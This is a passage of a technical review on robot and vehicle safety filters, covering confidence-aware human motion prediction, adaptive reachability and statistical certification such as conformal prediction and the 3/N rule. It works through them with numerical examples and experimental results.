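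Drivers had almost no failures with the smooth filter, significantly fewer than without assistance. They also had fewer failures than with the last-resort filter, but this difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in collisions. The smooth filter intervened for more of the session than the last-resort filter (30.3% compared with 19.7%) but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305, on controls ranging from −1 to 1). Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control and more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter. In this test, the size of the corrections seems to have mattered more to drivers than how often they occurred.

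Oh and colleagues also conclude that their filter doesn't reduce drivers' sense of control compared with no assistance. The evidence for this is weaker, because unassisted drivers reported the most control on average, and a non-significant difference between groups of 25 and 29 doesn't show that the filter had no effect.

The filter's limit is the estimated physical safe set, not a model of what the driver believes to be safe. The filter uses the driver's input only to choose among acceptable controls. The limit has no formal guarantee because it depends on a trained network. The training also treated opponents as part of the environment rather than as adversaries. Allowing for a worst-case opponent would have ruled out side-by-side racing and overtaking.

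The final session tested whether drivers had come to rely on the filters. Average lap times rose in both filter groups once the assistance ended, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences between groups were not significant, but the researchers consider over-reliance a possible explanation for the slower laps.

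## Adjusting the assumed behaviour while the system runs

The control constraint that Leung and colleagues (2022) learned from drivers stays fixed after training, so the ego car has no guaranteed defence against a driver who violates it. A robot can instead compare people's behaviour with its predictions while it runs, and guard against a wider range of behaviour when the predictions fail. Leung and colleagues caution that the safety of such adaptive methods depends on the quality of the prediction model. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) accept in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* that no model is perfect, and that another agent can always move in a way that the model assigned too little probability. Their method therefore also estimates how much the robot should trust the model.

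### Confidence in a prediction model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had introduced the idea a year earlier, for a small quadcopter that shares a room with someone on foot. The robot models the person as noisily rational, which means that they usually take the best action for reaching their goal but sometimes take a worse one. If Q(x, u) is the value of action u in state x, the probability of that action is

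P(u | x, β) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / sum over all actions u′ of e^(βQ(x, u′))

For a walker, Q is minus the sum of the next step's length and the distance then left to the goal. If the goal is 10 m straight ahead and each step is 1 m long, a step forwards has the value −10 and a step sideways −11.05. The sideways step is about 36,000 times less likely than the forward one when β = 10, but only 5% less likely when β = 0.05.

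Researchers usually interpret β as how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, because a person who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly even if the robot hasn't detected the spill. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each observed action, it multiplies each probability by P(u | x, β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

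Suppose there are only two values, a high one that trusts the model and a low one that doesn't, and the robot gives the trusted model a probability of 0.9. The person then swerves, which has a probability of 0.02 under the trusted model and 0.2 under the alternative. The new probability of the trusted model is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.018 / 0.038 = 0.47

A second swerve would reduce it to 0.08.

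The loss of confidence widens the region that the robot avoids. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any route point where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. Before the first swerve, the probability that the person would swerve twice in a row was 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.44%, so the robot could plan to fly through a spot that the person could reach only that way. After the first swerve, the probability of two more is 2.1%, so the robot has to avoid the spot that those two swerves would lead to.

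Each swerve in this example divides the odds on the trusted model by ten. A robot that started with a probability of 0.999 would need three swerves before its confidence fell to one half, so a long stretch of predictable walking could make it slow to react. To limit this, Fisac and colleagues let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations. If the probabilities moved a tenth of the way each time, the trusted model's probability could never be above 0.95 at the start of an update.

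The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three versions of a simulated quadcopter. An adaptive version inferred β, and the other two fixed it at 10 and 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three versions performed similarly. When people had to walk around a spill that was missing from the model, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, and both fixed versions came closer. The adaptive version also reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

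The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, which fits the method's assumption that they ignore it. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) describes a live demonstration with two quadcopters and two people. The prediction model did not include people avoiding each other, so when the two people stepped around each other, the predictions spread out and one quadcopter waited for a person to pass.

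The method is stricter about the quadcopter's motion than about the person's. A reachability calculation gives the farthest that wind and other disturbances can push the quadcopter off its planned route, and the planner keeps that whole margin clear. For the person, the planner uses probabilities, and it approximates the collision risk of a whole route by the highest risk at any single moment. If a route passed three spots, each with a 1% risk from a different path the person might take, the true risk would be 3%, but the estimate would be 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and argue that the robot can replan as the risk rises. Replanning works only while the quadcopter can still get out of the way, and in their example it flies at no more than 0.25 m/s while the person walks at about 1 m/s.

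Even with no confidence (β = 0), these predictions are less cautious than the worst case, because they assume the person chooses every action with equal probability. With eight possible directions, the probability of three consecutive steps straight towards the robot is 1/512, or about 0.2%. This is below the planner's limit, so the robot doesn't guard against that movement. This may be why the version with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people near the spill than the adaptive version did.

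### Discarding only the unlikely actions

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, avoid this problem by using the probabilities only to decide which actions to rule out. The person may take any action from the set

U(z) = {u : P(u | z) ≥ δ}

where δ is a chosen threshold and z combines the person's position with the robot's current belief about their goal. The robot treats all remaining actions as equally possible and computes every position they could lead to. A run of moderately likely steps towards the robot therefore stays in the prediction, however small the probability of the whole run. The calculation also has to track the belief, because each future step would change which actions the robot considers likely next.

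In their example, a person may be heading for either of two goals. For each goal, the direction of travel follows a normal distribution centred on the goal, with a standard deviation of 45°. Suppose the goals lie 45° to the left and 45° to the right, and the robot is 80% sure that the person wants the left one. The probability densities per radian are 0.42 towards the left goal, 0.31 straight ahead and 0.16 towards the right goal. A threshold of 0.2 rules out walking towards the right goal, but a threshold of 0.1 allows it. Both thresholds rule out turning round, which has a density of only 0.006, although people do sometimes turn round.

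With a probability threshold of zero, the method returns the full worst-case prediction, and with a high threshold it can be overconfident. According to Bansal and colleagues, the prediction is safe to rely on if every action whose probability meets the threshold under the person's true behaviour also meets it under the robot's current belief. The prediction then contains every position the person could reach through such actions. The model can be wrong about how likely each action is, as long as it doesn't put any of these actions below the threshold.

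The researchers tested the method with a simulated person who walked to an unmodelled goal midway between the two known ones. A standard Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the space straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. The thresholded version kept that space in its prediction, and the robot avoided the collision. The researchers demonstrated the same situation with a wheeled robot and a human participant but did not report collision rates. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) developed the approach further. Bajcsy's thesis illustrates the benefit of this approach with a case in which a robot using the full worst-case prediction had to leave the environment to avoid the person.

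Because the belief is part of the state, the same calculation can show how long the robot's belief takes to change. Bansal and colleagues considered a person who either walks nearly straight or moves in random directions. The robot started with 10% confidence in straight walking and had to reach 90%. This took at least 3.2 seconds, when the person walked exactly straight, and up to 11.2 seconds, when the person kept veering by 15°. They suggest that the robot should guard against both kinds of behaviour until the longer time has passed.

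### Drivers who respond to the robot

These models leave out people's reactions to the robot. On a road, drivers react to one another, and a merge is often safe only if the other driver makes room. Bajcsy's thesis includes a version, developed with Tian and colleagues, that models the other driver as a player in a game. The robot car infers whether the driver is leading or following in the game, and how well the game model fits the driver's behaviour.

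If the driver appears to cooperate, the method restricts the driver's controls in the reachability calculation, which shrinks the backward reachable tube. If the driver's behaviour stops fitting the model, the method returns to the full tube. In a simulated merge with a cooperative driver, the full tube made the robot car swerve unnecessarily and then give up the merge, while the adaptive tube did not. In another simulation, the method inferred the driver's role but did not check whether the driver's behaviour still fit the model. The tube stayed too small when the driver departed from the model, and the cars collided.

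On recorded traffic, the adaptive tube produced fewer safety violations than the full tube. If a violation means that a recorded car entered the tube, a smaller tube would have fewer violations without making anyone safer. The simulated collision is better evidence because it shows that the method depends on its check.

### Learning the bounds themselves

A robot can also learn the range of a disturbance directly. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2018) estimates the disturbance with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate for each state and a standard deviation that is small near past measurements and larger elsewhere. The worst-case calculation then uses the estimated range instead of a fixed bound. During operation, the system keeps checking new measurements against that range, and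 the safety controller intervenes earlier if they no longer support it. The paper demonstrates the method on a quadrotor.

In the wet-road example, an assumed loss of up to 2 m/s² gave a stopping distance of 50 m at 20 m/s. If measurements then suggest a loss of 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s², a range of three standard deviations allows for a loss of up to 1.25 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to 42.1 m. This shorter distance applies only where the car has braked before, because the standard deviation is larger on roads where the car has taken no measurements.

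In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) learn each nearby driver's control range by starting with a small range and expanding it, which makes the planner more cautious. The range is an ellipse of forward and sideways accelerations, deliberately set at first to only 0.2 m/s² forward and 0.1 m/s² sideways. When the planner observes an acceleration outside the ellipse, it replaces the ellipse with the smallest one that contains both the old ellipse and the new observation.

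From this range, the planner computes every position the driver could reach over the next four seconds. An acceleration of 0.2 m/s² can shift a car by only 1.6 m in that time. If the driver then accelerates at 2 m/s², the forward limit rises to about 16 m. The ellipse never shrinks, so one sudden manoeuvre makes the planner permanently more cautious about that driver. Yang and colleagues point out that including the worst-case accelerations from the start can make the method compatible with a worst-case analysis. But new observations would then never enlarge the ellipse, and the planner would stay at its most cautious throughout.

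The planner also prepares two trajectories at once. The nominal trajectory assumes that other cars keep their present velocity. The contingency trajectory avoids everywhere the other cars could be, given their learned ranges. The two must be identical for the first 0.4 seconds, so any step of the nominal plan that the car carries out is also the first step of a contingency plan.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a scene from the NGSIM highway data in which a car changes lanes, pauses and then abruptly cuts in front of the ego car. They varied the initial headway in 11 steps and ran the scene three times at each step.

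| Planner | Collisions | Smallest distance | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ranges, with contingency plan | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.31 m/s | 3.13 m/s³ |
| Fixed range of ±3 m/s², with contingency plan | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.75 m/s | 7.08 m/s³ |
| Learned ranges, without contingency plan | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.28 m/s | 10.23 m/s³ |
| Constant velocity only, same planner | 27.27% | 0.31 m | 19.86 m/s | 3.21 m/s³ |
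| Constant velocity only, older planner | 18.18% | 0.35 m | 20.21 m/s | 3.83 m/s³ |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as roughness. The full method was 23% faster than the version with a fixed range. The two versions differ only in the range they assume, so the learned range accounts for the gain. The researchers call the fixed range the worst case, although cars can brake much harder than 3 m/s². The contingency plan also seems to matter, since the older method with learned ranges alone was the slowest of the five.

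Even 33 independent runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9%, and these runs were small variations on one scene. The method also avoided collisions at ten times the sensor noise, but its mean speed fell to 15.9 m/s. In a simulated junction, it passed other cars with at least 0.55 m to spare, while both constant-velocity planners crashed. In tests with 1:10-scale cars, the ellipse grew quickly around an erratic driver and stayed small around a steady one.

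Yang and colleagues prove that, in normal driving, the planner will keep finding a safe trajectory, but only from one update of the learned ranges until four seconds (one planning horizon) before the next. A single acceleration outside a driver's range triggers an update, so the guarantee doesn't cover the four seconds before a driver does something new, as the car that cut in did. The proof also requires settings that the tests didn't use, such as trajectory curves of order 50 or more for a 50-step plan, when the tests used order 10. The researchers expect the result to extend to trajectories built from several simpler curves.

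### Constraints that a person adds in words

A person may also change what counts as failure while the robot is running. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets someone tell a robot to avoid an expensive rug or an area behind caution tape, which an ordinary obstacle map would show as free floor. A vision-language model, which connects images with text, finds the described object in the robot's camera image and draws a box around it. The system projects the box onto the floor, adds it to the failure set, and recomputes the backward reachable tube.

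The recomputation starts from the previous value function instead of the distance to the failure set. A new obstacle usually changes the values in only part of the state space, so the solver has fewer values to correct.

The forbidden region depends heavily on the wording of the description. In a simulated room with an exercise area, "floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true area, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true area. The method only adds regions to the failure set, so a mistaken region would keep the robot out of usable space for the rest of its run.

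In two simulated homes, only one of the four versions, the full system, avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas a person had described. The version that gave the new areas to the planner but had no safety filter failed in both homes. A real robot using the full system also stayed out of an area marked with caution tape. It took 26.2 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 17.6 seconds for a version that drove through the taped area.

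Santos and colleagues then varied when the person spoke. The update took 3 seconds in this test. The robot avoided the mat when it received the command after 6 or 9 seconds, but when the command came after 12 seconds, the robot was already too close and drove onto the mat. The filter could then only choose the control that would get the robot off fastest. The simulated robot had a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, so it couldn't stop and wait for the new tube. The real robot could, and stopping as soon as someone speaks would be a sensible fallback for any robot that can stand still safely.

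### When detection comes too late

Late detection is a problem for all of these methods. In Bajcsy's analysis of a simulated bookstore, an initially undecided robot needed at least 0.9 to 2.72 seconds to detect that a person wasn't following its model, depending on where the person was. These minimums assume that the person behaves as informatively as possible. At 1 m/s, the person would walk 0.9 to 2.7 m in that time.

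Recognising the change sooner helps only if the robot can still escape. In the car-following example, where the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the ego car needs a gap of at least 8.3 m even if it responds instantly, so no detector could prevent a crash at a gap of 3 m. With a gap of 15 m, the ego car has a third of a second to detect the change and start braking.

The car on the wet road has the same problem. With a learned stopping distance of 42.1 m, it may approach to within 45 m of the wall at 20 m/s without braking. If the wet road then reduces braking by the full 2 m/s², the loss measured when the car first brakes is six standard deviations above the estimate. The check would easily detect this, but the car needs 50 m to stop and hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. The check could not have detected the loss much earlier, because driving without braking provides little information about how well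 the car can brake.

When the system switches to assuming a wider range of behaviour, it must be inside the safe set computed for that range. It must also have stayed inside that set during the time needed to detect the change, compute a response and carry it out, whatever the other agent did. A fallback that ends after a few seconds must leave the system somewhere it can remain safe. Yang and colleagues assume that a manoeuvre such as controlled braking can do this, provided that other drivers do nothing deliberately hostile beyond the planning horizon. Braking may not be enough if the driver behind fails to slow down, as in the example of three cars in one lane.

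A robot that always meets these conditions never leaves the worst-case safe set, so learning about people can't extend the region in which it has a full guarantee. Learning can still improve what the robot does inside that region. In Bajcsy's example, a robot doesn't know whether a person will walk straight on or turn left. Guarding against both for the whole plan is safe but slow. In one test, the robot planned to commit to one of the two possibilities after a time chosen by rule of thumb. That time was too short to tell them apart, and the plan led to a collision. When the robot instead guarded against both for the longest time that learning could take, its plan was safe and efficient.

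The adaptive tube and Yang and colleagues' learned ranges let the car enter states outside the worst-case safe set, where a sudden change in another driver's behaviour could cause a crash. Whether the shorter gaps and higher speeds are worth that risk depends on how often drivers make such changes, which a test with one car cutting in 33 times can't measure.

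## What a finite set of demonstrations can certify

The planner that avoided a collision in all 33 runs of the cut-in scene could still have a true collision rate of about 9%, even if the runs were independent. The calculation behind this figure applies to any failure that nobody has observed yet. If each of N independent cases fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

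p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After 10,000 cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% per case, because at any higher rate the probability of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the same rule, three divided by the number of cases, to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

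Suppose an engineer wants to assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 3 m/s², and finds no harder braking in 10,000 separate car-following episodes. Up to 1 in 3,333 future episodes could still contain harder braking. A car that goes through 100 such episodes a day might meet it about once a month, while following at a gap of only 3 m. To lower that limit to one in a million, the engineer would need 3 million episodes without harder braking.

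The rule uses only the number of cases. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for including other relevant knowledge and warn that using the upper limit out of caution may backfire. For example, an engineer who knows that cars can brake at 8 m/s² has good reason to expect harder braking than calm recordings contain.

Counting every frame of driving data can make N look much larger than it is. A camera that takes 10 frames per second produces 10,000 frames in 17 minutes, perhaps all of them behind the same driver. If that driver isn't braking hard in one frame, the next frame adds almost no information. If the 10,000 frames come from 100 separate episodes, N is 100 and the upper limit is 3%, not 0.03%. N may be even smaller if the episodes share a driver, a road or a snowstorm.

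### Conformal prediction

The 3/N rule tests a limit that somebody has already chosen. Conformal prediction works the other way round, starting from an acceptable failure rate α and using recorded cases to find a limit that meets it. For a program that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, the steps are:

1. Collect n recorded cases that played no part in training the program.
2. For each case, measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position. This is the calibration score.
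3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Draw a circle with this radius around every new prediction.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m, every circle has a radius of 1.2 m.

The method assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 95% probability that it is among the lowest 95 and the pedestrian is inside the circle. This probability holds however bad the program is, although a bad program will produce large circles.

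The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer could have collected. About 1 in 20 sets of 99 cases gives a circle that contains fewer than 91% of future pedestrians. An engineer who wants confidence in one particular set can collect more cases or choose a higher rank. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a higher rank. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, the standard rank is 901, but the paper's formula gives 939 for 95% confidence that the region covers at least 90% of future cases.

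### Guarantees for a whole trip

A planner needs the circles to hold at every step of a trip. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses a union bound: the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. To keep the total probability within 5% over 100 steps, each step may have only a 0.05% chance of a miss. The rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9995⌉ must not exceed n, so the engineer needs at least 1,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the method returns an infinite circle. With exactly 1,999, the radius is the largest error in the data, so a single odd recording can determine it.

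Their planner keeps the robot outside the circles and replans at every step. With a safety distance of 0.5 m and a radius of 1.2 m, it would keep the robot at least 1.7 m from the predicted position. They treat each whole trajectory as one case. In a simulation with three pedestrians, they used 2,000 calibration trajectories and allowed a 5% failure rate over 20 steps. The pedestrians stayed within their circles at every step in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%. The union bound probably explains much of the excess over the required 95%, because a pedestrian who is outside the circle at one step will often be outside it at the next, and the bound counts the two misses separately.

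The second test had a car cross a junction with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator, using 60-step runs and 1,500 calibration trajectories. A union bound that divided the permitted 5% failure rate over all 60 steps would have set the radius to the largest recorded error. Because data were limited, Lindemann and colleagues divided it over only 30 steps, which let them use the second-largest error. Over the full run, the permitted failure rates then add up to 10%. They also let the planner relax the distance constraint when it could find no other plan. The car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%. The measured rate is encouraging, but the 5% theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

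The theorem also assumes that the planner can find an acceptable plan at every step. A control-invariant safe set ensures that a safe action always exists, but a probabilistic prediction of where pedestrians will walk does not.

More recent methods avoid the union bound by giving each trajectory a single score. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) divides each prediction error by a typical error for that step and takes the largest result over all steps and agents as the score. For a 5% failure rate, 19 calibration trajectories are enough, whatever their length, though with so few the worst trajectory would set the size of the regions.

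### Checking a learned tube

The same statistics can test a safe set computed by a neural network such as DeepReach. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, take all states where the learned value exceeds some threshold and draw N of them at random. They simulate each one under the learned safety controller and count the k states that lead to failure. They then look for an ε that satisfies

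sum from i = 0 to k of (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The left side is the probability of finding k or fewer failures if a share ε of the set were unsafe. So, with confidence at least 1 − β, the unsafe share is at most ε. For k = 0 and β = 0.05, this gives the 3/N rule again.

The formula comes from scenario optimisation, which requires a constraint to hold in N sampled cases, apart from k that the engineer may discard, instead of in nearly all cases. Lin and Bansal prove that this kind of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem, so both methods give the same bound. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version without discarded cases, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where d is the number of quantities fitted to the samples. For d = 1, ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, it requires 1,582 samples. Making β a thousand times smaller raises this only to 2,964,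 but reducing ε to 0.1% raises it to 15,816.

Lin and Bansal tested their method on three cars that must avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables. An earlier method that tolerated no failures certified a safe volume of 0.56 (presumably as a share of the state space) at a safety level of 99.999%. By accepting a level of 99.974%, they increased the volume to 0.81, but the permitted unsafe share rose 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%. For one candidate set, they found 731 failures among 3,684,118 simulated states, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

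They also retrained the networks on simulated outcomes, penalizing optimistic errors much more heavily than conservative ones. At a required safety level of 99.99%, this increased the certified volume from 0.782 to 0.80 for the three cars and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a landing rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, retraining produced a certified volume of 0.19, where the original network had yielded no certifiable set.

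Several later methods build on this correction. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts the error bound from a learned value function, which shrinks the safe set but leaves the gradient unchanged. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) calibrates when a system switches from its ordinary controller to the learned safety controller. Some such check is needed, since a DeepReach-based controller steers into an obstacle in some of the trajectories in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026).

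The percentages depend on how the test states were drawn. Suppose 0.01% of a safe set's volume is unsafe, and all of it lies in a thin layer along the edge. If that layer makes up 1% of the set's volume, then 1% of the layer is unsafe. A safety filter intervenes mostly near the edge, so it could encounter unsafe states far more often than a uniform sample suggests.

Smith and colleagues first compute a coarse safe set offline. When a simulated racing drone leaves that set, they concentrate samples nearby by placing a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulating flights from random states in the ball. If any flight fails, they shrink the ball to exclude that state and draw a new batch. The method improved the rate of safe overtaking, but the statistical guarantee applies only to the final batch, and they leave certifying the whole procedure to future work. Repeated testing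 can mislead because a set with a 1% failure rate has a 13% chance of passing a test with 200 samples, but a 76% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

### 99% of cases, or every disturbance

Suppose the car ahead brakes at no more than 3 m/s² in 99% of episodes, and the ego car therefore keeps a gap of 3 m at 20 m/s. With ten episodes a day, the ego car will encounter harder braking about once every ten days. The worst-case gap of 28.3 m covers every pattern of braking up to 8 m/s², regardless of how often drivers brake hard.

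A 99% guarantee can also hold when the method always fails in a particular condition. If 1% of trips take place on ice, the predictions can fail on every one of them without violating the guarantee. A passenger on an icy morning has no protection, and the predictions would fail across a whole fleet on the same day.

Nor does the percentage limit how far a prediction can be off. If one pedestrian in 200 runs into the road while the rest stay on the pavement, a region that covers only the pavement meets a 99% target. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples are needed to rule out such gaps. They consider a system without control inputs, and require that no point it can reach after time T be more than a distance r from the estimated set, and the reverse. Even with smooth dynamics and a starting set without thin spikes, the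 number of samples has to grow roughly as

(e^(LT) / r)^n

where n is the number of state variables and L limits how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. Halving r multiplies the number of samples by 8 with three variables and by 1,024 with ten. If L is 1 per second, each additional second multiplies it by about 20 with three variables and 22,000 with ten. Liu and colleagues prove that no estimator based on independent samples can avoid this growth. In their experiments, a search for extreme cases reduced the number of samples but not how fast it grew with the number of variables. Sampling is cheap in high dimensions only because a statement about 99% of cases is easier to establish than one about every reachable state.

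Lin and Bansal tested without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. A simulation can follow one pattern of wind or braking from each starting state. Confirming that the state is safe against every pattern would require finding the most harmful one, which is the original reachability problem.

Some methods state a guarantee from demonstrations without giving a percentage. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) builds control-invariant sets for a robot arm from demonstrations, without a model of the dynamics, and presents the result as an "execution guarantee". But the guarantee assumes the demonstrations cover the region around the goal well enough, and a finite number of them can support that assumption only statistically.

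### When the robot changes the cases

All of these percentages depend on the assumption that future cases resemble the recorded ones. A robot that uses a larger safe set can break this assumption by entering states that the demonstrators avoided, such as a 3 m gap where they kept 20 m, or by changing how people behave around it. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't influence the pedestrians, which they consider approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. Their assumption is therefore least likely to hold when engineers use the data to justify less conservative driving.

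Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and a prediction program that ignores this reaction. Methods that calibrated the predicted region only once gave it a radius of about 0.54, when about 0.78 was needed. The pedestrian's path stayed within the region in almost none of the runs, against a target of 90%. Some of these misses may have been harmless, because the pedestrian was stepping away from the car, but the calibrated percentage was no longer valid.

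One response is adaptive conformal prediction, which enlarges the regions after misses and shrinks them after successes. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies it to motion planning, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the regions to block unsafe actions. The method doesn't need exchangeable data, but *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) points out that it ensures coverage only as a long-run average. An average of 95% over 1,000 steps allows 50 misses, and at ten steps per second these could all occur within the same five seconds, such as when a child runs into the road.

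Robust conformal prediction instead enlarges the regions in advance to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. If the distance is large, the regions become too big to be useful. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the distance by measuring current conditions, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic calibration errors for those conditions. They then add a margin for the remaining mismatch.

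Rahaman and colleagues tested this in ten simulated environments in which two other agents headed for gradually shifted goals. A single fixed calibration led to frequent safety violations when the robot followed its first plan without updating it. With the added margin, the planner was almost always safe and met its 90% coverage target in all ten environments, including five that the generating model had not seen in training. However, the method took up to half a second per step, while the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second. It also needs an estimate of the remaining mismatch, which they say nobody can know without prior information. Where data from the new conditions are missing, they use data from the most similar known conditions. They leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work.

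Feldman and colleagues note that their warning system loses coverage only if there is a change in the distribution of states in which the robot fails. Some shifts, such as starting farther from the obstacles, may barely change that distribution.

The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deals directly with shifts that the robot causes. It starts with a radius known to be safe, runs the robot, and measures the radius q that the new data would support. Before adopting a smaller radius, it adds an allowance for how much people's behaviour could change in response to the new plan. If the current radius is r and q is smaller, the next radius is

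(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ limits how much a change in radius can alter people's paths. In a test with one controlled quadcopter among five others, the starting radius was 8 m, the first measurement gave 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After four more updates it was 1.02 m, smaller than the 1.31 m that a single calibration would have kept. Coverage stayed above 90% throughout. There were no safety violations, but the simpler methods had none either, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour.

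The guarantee requires that small changes in the robot's plan cause only small changes in anyone's response. This is doubtful for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, who may wait for a car but step out if it is slightly slower. The first radius must also be safe before there is any data on how people react to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the robot might follow, so the method still has to start from something close to a worst-case bound before it can become less cautious.

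## Safe reinforcement learning with computed and demonstrated sets

A reinforcement learner doesn't know at first which controls earn reward and which lead to failure, and it finds out by trying them. If the learner drove the car towards the wall, it would at first brake more or less at random, and it would learn that 25 m is too close at 20 m/s only by hitting the wall from there. In the lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac (2022) notes that neither exploring nor exploiting can succeed unless the system stays safe.

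Crashes in a simulator waste only computing time, but a real machine needs a safe set before its first trial, when it has no data of its own. The computed approach gets this set from a model or a simulator. A filter built on the set can supervise any learning algorithm. The framework of Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues does this with only approximate knowledge of the system. The demonstrated approach starts from earlier successful runs, sometimes just one.

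### A safety value that a learner can estimate

Most reinforcement learning estimates a sum of future rewards, whereas the safety value V is a minimum over time. In discrete steps and without disturbances, it satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

where l(x) is the present distance to failure and f(x, u) is now the next state. A grid solver starts from V = l and works backwards. A learner starts from arbitrary guesses, and some of these never improve.

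Suppose a car can be in one of three states, "far", "near" and "crashed", with l equal to 2, 1 and −1. From "far" it can stay where it is or drive on to "near". From "near" it is going too fast to stop, so it crashes whatever it does. The true values are 2 for "far" and −1 for the other two. If the learner's guesses all start at 0, its guess for "far" stays at 0 forever, because the best option there is to stay, and the estimated value of staying is that same guess. Any value for "far" from −1 to 2 would satisfy the equation.

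Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

With γ = 0.9, the first update gives "far" the value 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2. The second gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, because staying (0.2) now has a higher value than driving on (0.1). For "near", the first update gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The second uses the new value of "crashed", −1, and gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.

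| State | l | Initial guess | After one update | After two updates | Limit | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 | 2 |
| Near | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Crashed | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The discounted update is a contraction. If two sets of guesses differ by at most e, their updates differ by at most γe, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues checked values learned this way against analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than a grid can handle.

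Discounting raises the value of "near" from −1 to −0.8, and any error it introduces is always upward. The present distance l(x) is never below the true value, so averaging it in can only raise the estimate. A discounted safe set therefore contains the whole true safe set and may also contain unsafe states.

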